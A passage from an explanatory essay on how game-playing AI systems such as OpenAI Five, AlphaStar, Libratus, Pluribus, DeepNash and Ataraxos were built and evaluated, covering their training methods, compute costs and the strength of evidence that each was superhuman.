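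The player also had the advantage of receiving all the visible information at once, while humans have to click around the map and menus for it. Its reaction time was only a little faster, averaging 217 milliseconds compared with a typical 250 for humans.

The results against professionals, and Rerun's later dominance over the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG, are good evidence of superhuman play in the 17-hero game, but they do not establish it for Dota 2 as professionals play it. An examiner would have to set the hero pool before the builder starts, because a builder that could choose its own restrictions could make the task much easier.

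### New algorithms and engineering

OpenAI found that PPO, an existing method of adjusting a network's weights, worked when given enough practice. It had expected to need new algorithms, particularly ones that plan at several levels of detail. Self-play and networks with memory also existed already, and OpenAI wrote that achieving and using the necessary scale of training "was the bulk of our research effort". AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, relied on more elaborate training against a league of opponents.

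Running a known algorithm at this scale still raised unanswered questions. At first, the rollout workers sent complete matches to the optimisers, so the data was hours old when it arrived, and the resulting adjustments were often useless or harmful. In later tests, even a few minutes' delay slowed learning considerably. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of training. Multiplying the data and machines by eight made early training only about 2.5 times as fast.

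These were experimental findings, and the team needed them to build the system. Surgery was also a technical contribution, although it extended an existing way of enlarging networks. But the research was less careful than Wu's work on KataGo. Full-scale comparisons cost too much, so the team made many choices from habit or preliminary tests. One of these, penalizing heroes for leaving assigned parts of the map, turned out to help little. The code that first beat good amateurs in 2018 also contained serious bugs, including one that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25.

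Most of the work on OpenAI Five was engineering. Its main scientific result was that an existing algorithm could learn such a long game, which many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had doubted. A builder today would know this from the start. It would also need less surgery, because its game would be fixed, while OpenAI's changed every two weeks. It would still have to choose the inputs and rewards, find its own bugs and decide whether a disappointing run needed a new idea or just more training.

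## StarCraft II: AlphaStar

While OpenAI was scaling up a known algorithm, DeepMind was working on StarCraft II, a video game for which ordinary self-play was not enough. DeepMind trained its player with a new method. In 2019 the player, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, but it did not become superhuman.

In Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. Playing in real time, they gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they have to scout. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶, since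 a player can give an order to any group of units and target almost any point. A game takes thousands of actions over about ten minutes.

### Learning from human games

Training began with imitation learning. DeepMind trained one network for each race to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting networks rated above 84% of ranked human players before any self-play.

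The team also gave the network an extra input that summarised the player's strategy in each recorded game. The summary included the first 20 units and buildings the player made. With this input, a single network could learn many human strategies and follow whichever one the summary described.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which AlphaStar learned from wins and losses in practice games. Human data was still essential. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the enemy's defences, put up several buildings in order, produce the aircraft, research invisibility and attack at the right moment. Doing only part of this is worse than not trying, so a program that explores at random learns to avoid the plan. AlphaStar therefore sometimes received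 extra reward for following a strategy from a human game. It was also penalised when its choices moved away from those of the imitation network.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these aids in shorter runs with one race on one map. On their internal rating scale, a version trained without human data scored 149, while the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scored 418. Imitation alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning with both aids scored 1,540. A builder working on a game with no large collection of human games would need another way to discover long plans.

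### Why self-play can go in circles

DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* uses rock, paper, scissors to illustrate the main weakness of self-play. If the first version of a player always chooses rock, the second, trained to beat it, always chooses paper. The third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but the fourth is no better than the first.

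StarCraft II has many cycles in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because an army that defeats one kind of opponent may be helpless against another. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles among the Protoss players that AlphaStar's training produced, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time.

One known remedy is to keep frozen copies of all earlier versions and practise against them equally often. This wastes many games on opponents that the player already beats, so DeepMind made harder opponents more frequent. If the player beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of

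(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents.

Suppose three frozen opponents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. The current player chooses rock 70% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 10%. Counting a draw as half a win, it scores 0.55 against rock, 0.20 against paper and 0.75 against scissors. With p at 1, the weights are 0.45, 0.80 and 0.25, so the player faces the paper opponent in 53% of its games, rock in 30% and scissors in 17%. Scissors does best against that mixture and rock does worst, so training moves the player away from rock. Training stops shifting the player's choices only when it chooses each option a third of the time, which is the strategy with an exploitability of zero.

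### The league

Training against old copies only exposes weaknesses that one of those copies happens to attack. If no earlier version ever played paper, the player would never learn that playing rock too often is a weakness. DeepMind therefore added exploiters, agents it trained to find weaknesses. An exploiter facing the player above would learn to choose paper every time, winning 70% of rounds. A frozen copy of the exploiter would then join the pool of opponents. DeepMind called this arrangement a league.

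| Type of agent | Number | Practice opponents | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one for each race | Current main agents and past players, with harder ones more often | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions while the exploiter is still losing badly | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players in the league | A quarter of the times a copy joins |

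Only the main agents had to be good all-round players. An exploiter could rely on a single trick, and the restarts made it more likely to find a different one next time. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen players.

The short test runs support this design. A player trained by plain self-play was rated almost as high as one trained with a mixture of self-play and past opponents, 1,519 against 1,540. But its win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the player trained with the mixture, so most of the forgetting did not show up in the overall rating. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

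### People, time and hardware

DeepMind and Blizzard had been working together for about two years before AlphaStar beat a professional. *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016) announced the collaboration in November 2016, and the tools for connecting programs to the game came out in August 2017. Progress was hard to predict even for people on the project. According to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), project leader Oriol Vinyals said in March 2018 that he did not know whether the program would be able to beat the best humans. In November, a month before AlphaStar first beat a professional, someone asked whether they could play against it that day, and he answered that it was "still a bit early".

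The Nature paper followed in October 2019, almost three years after the announcement. It has 42 authors and credits 32 of them with designing and building AlphaStar. As with OpenAI Five, nobody has published how much time each person spent.

In the final run, each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years in total. Around 50,000 processor cores ran up to 192,000 practice matches at a time. These figures exclude the test runs and an earlier league, which trained for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent. The finished player needed only one consumer graphics card to play.

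### The dispute over the January matches

Agents from the earlier league made AlphaStar famous. In private matches in December 2018, they beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each 5–0. DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019.

All ten games were Protoss against Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg and rated his Protoss play as "not pro level" (Synced, 2019). MaNa was a Protoss specialist who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). The argument was therefore mainly about how AlphaStar had beaten MaNa.

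The biggest complaint about AlphaStar was its speed. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, put its average at about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa. These averages are misleading because professionals press many keys that have no effect on the game. Korzekwa went through the recordings in five-second windows and found that MaNa's fastest moments in one game came early, when he was flicking between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where every order mattered. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds on six occasions. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa could not confidently identify anyone exceeding 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar also gave its orders directly to the game, so it never misclicked.

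Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, but acknowledged that it was subjective which actions counted as combat. DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, though it later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either opponent's. In a LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player called the debate misguided, arguing that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. That is a fair defence of fast thinking, but AlphaStar also had the advantage of not having to move a mouse by hand.

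The other complaint was that AlphaStar received details of every visible unit on the map at once, while humans have to move a camera to see each part of the map in detail. DeepMind trained a new version that had to use a camera, and rated it internally as almost as strong as the original. MaNa then beat this version in a live game on the day of the announcement by exploiting how poorly it handled its units.

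The new version lacked the full view of the map, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the players that beat MaNa, so either difference could have contributed to its loss. Korzekwa suspected that both did, but could not rule out that the December players had the same flaw and MaNa had needed more games to find it.

### The limits DeepMind accepted

For the version in the Nature paper, DeepMind trained a new league from the imitation networks and accepted tighter limits:

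- **Speed.** AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as one.
- **Vision.** It had to use a camera. Some details of enemy units outside the camera's view were hidden from it.
- **Reactions.** About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so surprises could catch it out.
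- **Scope.** It played all three races, on four maps instead of one.

TLO, who advised on these limits, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. By then he was also an author of the paper, so his approval was not independent. Korzekwa's check of games that opponents had posted online is more reassuring. AlphaStar's fastest bursts in those games reached only about 380 actions per minute and did not occur in combat. AlphaStar still had a few advantages, since it read lists of units instead of a picture and could select units anywhere on the map.

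The speed limit may even have helped AlphaStar learn. In a short test, removing it lowered AlphaStar's rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the program spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a range of strategies.

### Why Grandmaster was not superhuman

DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously on Blizzard's European online ranking ladder, against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Its ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

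Grandmaster is the league for the top 200 players in a region, and 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 people. So more than a hundred players on one continent alone probably rated higher than AlphaStar. TLO was one of them, with a rating of 6,334. By Vinyals and colleagues' ladder formula, a player with that rating should win about 54% of games against AlphaStar's Protoss and 81% against its Zerg.

The ladder was also not a demanding test of AlphaStar's weaknesses, because opponents did not know whom they were playing and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games do not directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. In the games Korzekwa looked at, it sometimes trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, or kept using a tactic that was plainly failing. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes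 one AI researcher who called the result essentially superhuman. Another, Dave Churchill, said AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world champion level. The ratings support Churchill's view that it was below that level, but perhaps not that it was far below.

Later results have not clearly settled whether a program can beat the best professionals under human-like limits. AlphaStar won informal games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the world's strongest players, at Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in November 2019. The developers of another program, StarCraft Commander, later reported that it beat top professionals at a live event and used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. These matches were short, so, like the MaNa series, they gave the professionals little time to find a flaw. No program appears to have played a long series against the world's leading players under limits that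 both sides agreed to beforehand.

### What this means for a grade

DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete, but AlphaStar would have failed a test that required a superhuman player. It would have failed even though the project had a large expert team, years of help from the game's maker and far more computation than most builders would get. The project still produced substantial research. The team developed a new training method, the league, and had to devise new ways of learning from games that older versions of the network had played. A builder that did comparable work and fell short by the same margin would have shown considerable research ability, but a pass-or-fail grade would not reflect it.

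Grading by strength helps, but the choice of scale matters. AlphaStar's imitation networks had an average rating of about 3,700, above 84% of players. League training raised the average to about 6,050, above 99.8% of players. The gain looks modest in percentiles, but most of the new research went into league training, so a percentile scale would hide much of what an examiner wanted to measure.

As with Go, a builder today would deserve less credit for the same result, because DeepMind published pseudocode for the league and its detailed settings. The grade would also depend on the limits on the player's speed and camera. Under the loose rules of December 2018, AlphaStar won every game against professionals, and an examiner who had not considered those limits in advance could easily have judged it superhuman.

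## Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, developed two poker programs. The first, Libratus, beat four specialists at the two-player game in 2017. In 2019, the year of AlphaStar's final run, they trained the second, Pluribus, on one server at an estimated cost of $144. Pluribus then beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

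Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise by any amount up to all their chips. The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

### Why hidden cards need a different method

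In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold and the bets win little, but if the player bluffs all the time, opponents learn to call. A poker program therefore has to find good probabilities for its actions, whereas a Go program can look for a single best move.

Libratus aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so it cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. It profits from the opponent's mistakes without needing to study the opponent.

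### Learning from regret

The programs approached equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a self-play method that Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published in 2007. The regret for an action is the extra amount the player would have won, over all its practice so far, by always choosing that action at a given decision instead of following its actual strategy. After each practice hand, the program updates the regret R(a) of every action *a*:

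R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v.

v(a) is what the action would have earned in that hand, and v is the average of v(a) over all actions, weighted by the player's current probability of choosing each one. The program can compute v(a) even for actions it did not take, because it controls every player at the table.

The next strategy comes from a rule called regret matching:

probability of a = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all actions),

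where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the program gives them all the same probability.

Suppose that in the last round the opponent bets $20, making the pot $60. The player can fold, call for $20, or raise by putting in $80, which this opponent always calls. All three regrets start at zero, so each action has a probability of one third. In the first practice hand, the opponent holds the weaker cards. Folding would earn $0, calling $60 and raising $120, for an average of $60. The regrets become −60 for folding, 0 for calling and +60 for raising, so the player will now always raise.

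In the second hand, the opponent holds the stronger cards. Calling would lose $20 and raising would lose $80. Since the player always raises, v is −80. Folding gains 80 points of regret, calling gains 60 and raising gains none, which brings the totals to 20, 60 and 60. The player will now fold with probability 1/7, call with probability 3/7 and raise with probability 3/7.

The strategy can keep swinging like this for a long time, but in a two-player game its average over all the practice hands approaches an equilibrium. Early mistakes can greatly slow this process. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives the example of three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first random choice produces huge regrets for the actions worth 0 and 1, and a popular version of CFR then takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action. Linear CFR takes 970 rounds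 because it gives round *t* a weight of *t*, so early rounds soon count for little.

### Libratus

Nobody could run CFR on 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Brown and Sandholm first shrank the game to about 10¹² by allowing only certain bet sizes and grouping similar hands. They then ran CFR on this smaller game to produce a strategy they called the blueprint.

The blueprint was detailed for the first two rounds of betting but rough for the last two. When play reached the third round, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It could not treat this part of the game in isolation, because the opponent might have played differently earlier to exploit the change. Libratus therefore looked for a strategy that left the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whichever cards the opponent held. Brown and Sandholm proved that if its estimates of those hands' values were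 off by at most Δ, the new strategy would be at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best possible refinement.

This search made a large difference. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The blueprint alone lost to the team's previous champion program by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With search, Libratus beat that program by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

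In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who split $200,000 based on their results. Libratus beat each player individually and won overall by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or more than $1.7 million in chips according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm calculated a probability of 0.0002 that luck alone would produce such a result.

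Libratus also improved during the match. Each night, without human help, it chose up to three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its blueprint handled poorly, and computed responses to them on a supercomputer. An examiner would have to decide in advance whether a player may keep learning like this during the exam, and on how much hardware.

### Why six players are harder

The guarantee behind Libratus does not hold with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that there is no known efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games, and that playing one might not be wise. They illustrate the second point with a game in which lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. With three sellers, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, and so do 1, 5 and 9. If one seller takes 12 from the first arrangement and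 another takes 1 from the second, they end up side by side, even though each has followed an equilibrium.

CFR still runs with six players, but its average strategy may not approach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as a goal and aimed to beat strong humans consistently. The evidence for Pluribus's strength has to come from its results, as it does for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

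### A rough plan and a short look ahead

Pluribus also starts from a blueprint, which it learned entirely through self-play. For each betting round after the first, the blueprint sorts all possible combinations of private and shared cards into just 200 groups. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first round and searches for a better strategy in later rounds.

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which takes far too long when several players remain. Pluribus often had to stop earlier and estimate the value of the positions it had reached. Chess programs do this routinely, but it fails in games with hidden information. In rock, paper, scissors, every choice is worth zero against an opponent who picks at random. A search that stops after the first player's choice therefore gives always playing rock the same score as mixing all three, even though a real opponent would soon exploit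 it.

Pluribus handles this by letting every remaining player, including itself, choose among four strategies for play beyond the point where the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that favour folding, calling or raising. Each version multiplies the blueprint's probability of the favoured action by five, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the folding version folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. Because opponents can switch among these strategies in the search, an unbalanced strategy, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, scores poorly and Pluribus avoids it.

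The search also has to keep Pluribus from revealing its cards through its bets. Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, balances its actions across all of them, and then plays the action chosen for the hand it actually holds. It can do this because there are only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, whereas Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces for the same approach.

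### The matches and the role of luck

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats of 10,000 hands each. In the first, it played five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results over 12 days. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information identifying their opponents and could not collude.

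Luck can easily hide a difference in skill over 10,000 hands, so the team used a correction called AIVAT. Suppose Pluribus raises half the time and calls half the time, and estimates that raising is worth $60 and calling $20, an average of $40. If it raises and wins $100, AIVAT subtracts the $20 by which the raise was better than average and records $80. It makes similar corrections for the cards. Poor estimates make the correction less useful but do not bias it, because the adjustments average out to zero. According to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), AIVAT cut the variance about ninefold, so 10,000 hands gave about as much information as 90,000 uncorrected ones.

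| Format | Pluribus's winnings per hand | Standard error | Probability of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 mbb | 25 mbb | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 32 mbb | 15 mbb | 0.014 |

Pluribus probably had a real advantage, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first result is about −1 to 97 mbb. A profit at a mixed table also shows only that Pluribus did better than its opponents on average, and the individual results were too noisy to show whether it was better than the strongest of the 13. The second format compares Pluribus with each person more directly. Elias lost 40 mbb, with a standard error of 22, while Ferguson lost 25 mbb, which could plausibly have been bad luck. The case for calling Pluribus superhuman is reasonable, but weaker than the case for Libratus.

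### What the $144 leaves out

Computing the blueprint took 12,400 core-hours, or eight days on a 64-core server, with no GPUs. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at $144, based on the price of renting spare cloud capacity. That covers only the compute for the final run. They chose the bet sizes by hand, after seeing which ones earlier versions of Pluribus had used, and have not published what those versions cost.

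The compute figures for Libratus are more complete. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* reports a total of about 25 million core-hours: about 6 million for the blueprint, 3 million for search, 3 million for the nightly improvements, and 13 million, more than half, for exploratory experiments and evaluation. Other published figures are lower, probably because they count different parts of the work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives around 15 million for developing the strategies, and Brown later gave 3 million, or about $100,000, for training. At that price per core-hour, the full 25 million would have cost about $830,000.

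Both papers have two authors, which understates how many people contributed. By 2019 Sandholm had led research on computer poker for more than 16 years. PSC's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* reports that the pair "essentially started over" after Libratus. That may be fair for the search, but Brown and Sandholm disclose that earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory makes up the bulk of Pluribus. They also relied on a long series of published results, several by other groups:

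| Published | Result | Use in Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CFR | Learning a strategy from self-play |
| 2009 | CFR that samples parts of the game | Making CFR practical in very large games |
| 2013 | A rule for translating unfamiliar bet sizes | Responding to bets the blueprint lacks |
| 2013–2015 | Better ways of grouping similar hands | Shrinking the game |
| 2018 | Search with a limited look-ahead for two players | The basis of the six-player search |
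| 2018 | AIVAT | Measuring the result |
| 2019 | Linear CFR | Faster learning |

This research is also why the final run cost only $144. Brown and Sandholm estimate that limited look-ahead reduced the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000, and that Linear CFR made learning about three times as fast. These are informed guesses, because they could not test each improvement separately against humans. Even so, the $144 understates the difficulty of the project, since much of the work went into reducing the cost.

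In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Brown recalls that the way to build Libratus became clear in early 2016 and that he then worked almost nonstop for a year. The team could not afford to hire professionals for practice matches. It tested Libratus against older programs, but the results were so noisy that he had no good idea of its win rate, and he worried that humans would find weaknesses in its play. A builder with a fixed budget would have the same trouble knowing when its player was ready.

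Today a builder could start from the published pseudocode for both programs. Researchers have also begun to automate the search for better versions of CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages successive strategies. Linear CFR was an improvement of this kind. But people supplied the framework and chose which parts the model could change, whereas Brown and Sandholm had to work out for themselves that six-player poker needed a new kind of search.

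## Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Pluribus conceals its cards by computing what it would do with every hand it could hold. Stratego has too many possible arrangements for this, because each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), had 34 authors, and its final training run would cost millions of dollars at 2025 prices. It lost to most of the top humans it played. In 2025 a small academic group trained Ataraxos for less than $8,000, and it easily beat the most successful Stratego player in history. Both programs learned from scratch through self-play, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on what makes such a project cheap.

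### How much Stratego hides

Stratego is a two-player war game on a 10-by-10 board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and normally the lower-ranked one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. Until a piece fights, the opponent has few clues to its identity except how it moves, so players often bluff.

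The 40 pieces include eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and smaller numbers of nine other types, so the number of possible arrangements is

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³.

A computer that listed a billion of these every second would need about 45 quadrillion years to list them all. The Ataraxos paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), explains that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

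Considering only the most likely arrangements does not solve the problem. Suppose a player charges a hidden piece at the enemy's General, which only the Marshal outranks. If the player does this only with the Marshal, the opponent learns to always run away, so a Scout could chase the General just as well. But the opponent learns to stand and fight if the player bluffs with Scouts too often. The right move with one piece depends on what the player would have done with other pieces, and a program has to find this balance without listing all the possibilities.

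### DeepNash

DeepNash did no search. It relied entirely on a neural network that DeepMind trained with an algorithm called regularised Nash dynamics, which aims for a Nash equilibrium and is meant to stop self-play from going in circles. The algorithm charges the player for departing from a reference strategy:

adjusted reward = r − η × log(π(a)/μ(a)).

Here r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the player's current probability of choosing action *a*, μ(a) is the reference strategy's probability of choosing it, and η sets the size of the penalty. The opponent has a matching penalty, and each side's penalty is added to the other's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. With these penalties, the two strategies converge instead of cycling. The strategies they converge to become the new reference, and the process repeats.

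In rock, paper, scissors, suppose η is 0.2 and both players' reference strategy is to choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The players settle at about 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors. With that as the new reference, they settle at 32% rock, 35% paper and 33% scissors. After the reference is updated once more, they settle within half a percentage point of the equilibrium, which is one third for each choice. In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate these steps.

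DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online platform for Stratego. In April 2022, it won 42 of the 50 games that DeepMind counted. Sokota and colleagues think this is weak evidence about top-level play. Most players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses or to use the same trick twice.

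A later result supports Sokota and colleagues, although they had a rival program to promote. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, among them Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos. DeepNash was evidently strong but not superhuman.

### How Ataraxos learned

Ataraxos uses separate networks for setup and play. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and each choice depends on the pieces already on the board. It learns from the results of games that start from its arrangements, with a bonus for variety, because an opponent could exploit a predictable setup. The move network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. It has 14.7 million weights, less than a tenth as many as OpenAI Five.

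The two networks learn together from the same games. When the team replaced the learned setups with random ones in a small test run, the player improved much less. Random setups are weak, and training on them also led the move network to make bad assumptions about where an opponent's pieces would be.

To keep self-play stable, Ataraxos also charges its move network for departing from a reference strategy, but in a different way from DeepNash. DeepNash kept the size of the charge constant and changed the reference. Ataraxos always uses the same reference, which picks a piece at random and then a random legal move for it, and gradually reduces the charge. In training round *t*, the size of the charge is

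0.05 / t^0.3.

The charge starts at 0.05, falls to about 0.006 by round 1,000 and ends at about 0.002 after some 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which controls how much each round changes the network's weights, falls by a factor of 20 over the run, because the network can safely change quickly while the charge is large but has to change more slowly as it shrinks. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the charge too slowly limited the player's progress. Reducing it too fast brought quick early gains, but the player's moves then became less varied, and it stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

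The team also left out most of the data. After each round, the program estimated every move's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the result was than the network had predicted. It then trained the move network only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This made each round about 2.5 times faster. Surprisingly, the player also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, and Sokota and colleagues do not claim to know why. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, later used a similar filter and halved the computation needed for each round.

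### Guessing the hidden pieces

Ataraxos searches before each move, which requires a third network, called the belief network. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one by one from what the player can see. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so once one piece is predicted to be the Marshal, no other piece can be. The team trained the network on Ataraxos's own practice games, where the identities of the hidden pieces were always known. To help it work against humans, who play very differently, the team randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

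The search works in three steps:

1. The belief network produces a sample of possible arrangements. If Ataraxos has 20 legal moves, for example, it draws about 50.
2. The program tries every legal move against every arrangement, which makes 1,000 continuations. In each one, the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have passed, and then estimates the result.
3. The program averages these estimates for each legal move and uses them to adjust the move network's probabilities. It then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

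The adjustment in the third step follows the formula

new probability of a ∝ [e^q(a) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022),

where q(a) is the average estimate for the move on a scale from −1 to +1, π(a) is the move network's probability and ρ(a) is the probability under the random reference strategy. Suppose there are two legal moves and the reference strategy gives each a probability of 0.5. The move network prefers A, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.2 for B, but the search estimates A's value at 0.10 and B's at 0.14. The new probability of B is about 0.64. The search has changed the player's preference, but A still gets more than a third of the probability, so the player remains hard to predict.

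Without the move network's term, the same small difference would make B almost certain. The team tested this version, and it played much worse than the move network with no search, with an Elo rating of 1,733 compared with 2,095. In the continuations, the opponent plays like the move network, so a search that relies on them alone learns to exploit that network's quirks, which other opponents don't share. The full search was rated 2,218. By the Elo formula, it should score about 67% against the network alone.

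The belief network accounts for part of that gain. When the team replaced the network's predictions with ones calculated as if the opponent had played at random, the rating fell to 2,148, though the two ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. Training the belief network took only an eighth of the total GPU time.

Unlike Pluribus, which works out what it would do with different cards, this search never works out what Ataraxos would do with a different set of pieces. It depends on the move network having learned a balanced strategy, and the formula limits how far any decision can stray from that strategy. This limit also restricts how much the search can gain from extra computing power. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), which presents another kind of search, developed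 for Fog of War chess, a form of chess with hidden information.

### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, for a fee of $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, which is a score of 85% if draws count as half. If the games had been independent, luck alone would very rarely have produced this result.

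Niemeijer had an important advantage because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, called this a large handicap for the program. He co-authored DeepNash, so he had no obvious reason to overstate its successor's strength. Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move on one GPU, so it did not win by spending more time on moves than a human could. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* is a public archive of all 20 games.

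Ataraxos also played anyone who wanted a game at the World Championship in August 2025, because a single opponent, however strong, might have had a style that suited the program. It won 38 out of 40 games. DeepNash had won 68% of its games at the same event two years earlier. The opponents differed and these were casual games, but the two results fit with Niemeijer beating DeepNash and losing heavily to Ataraxos. The evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman is good, and considerably better than the evidence for AlphaStar or Pluribus.

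The team also built a player for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and tested it against a human with and without search. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with three draws. With search, it won by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar program.

### A five-hundredfold fall in cost

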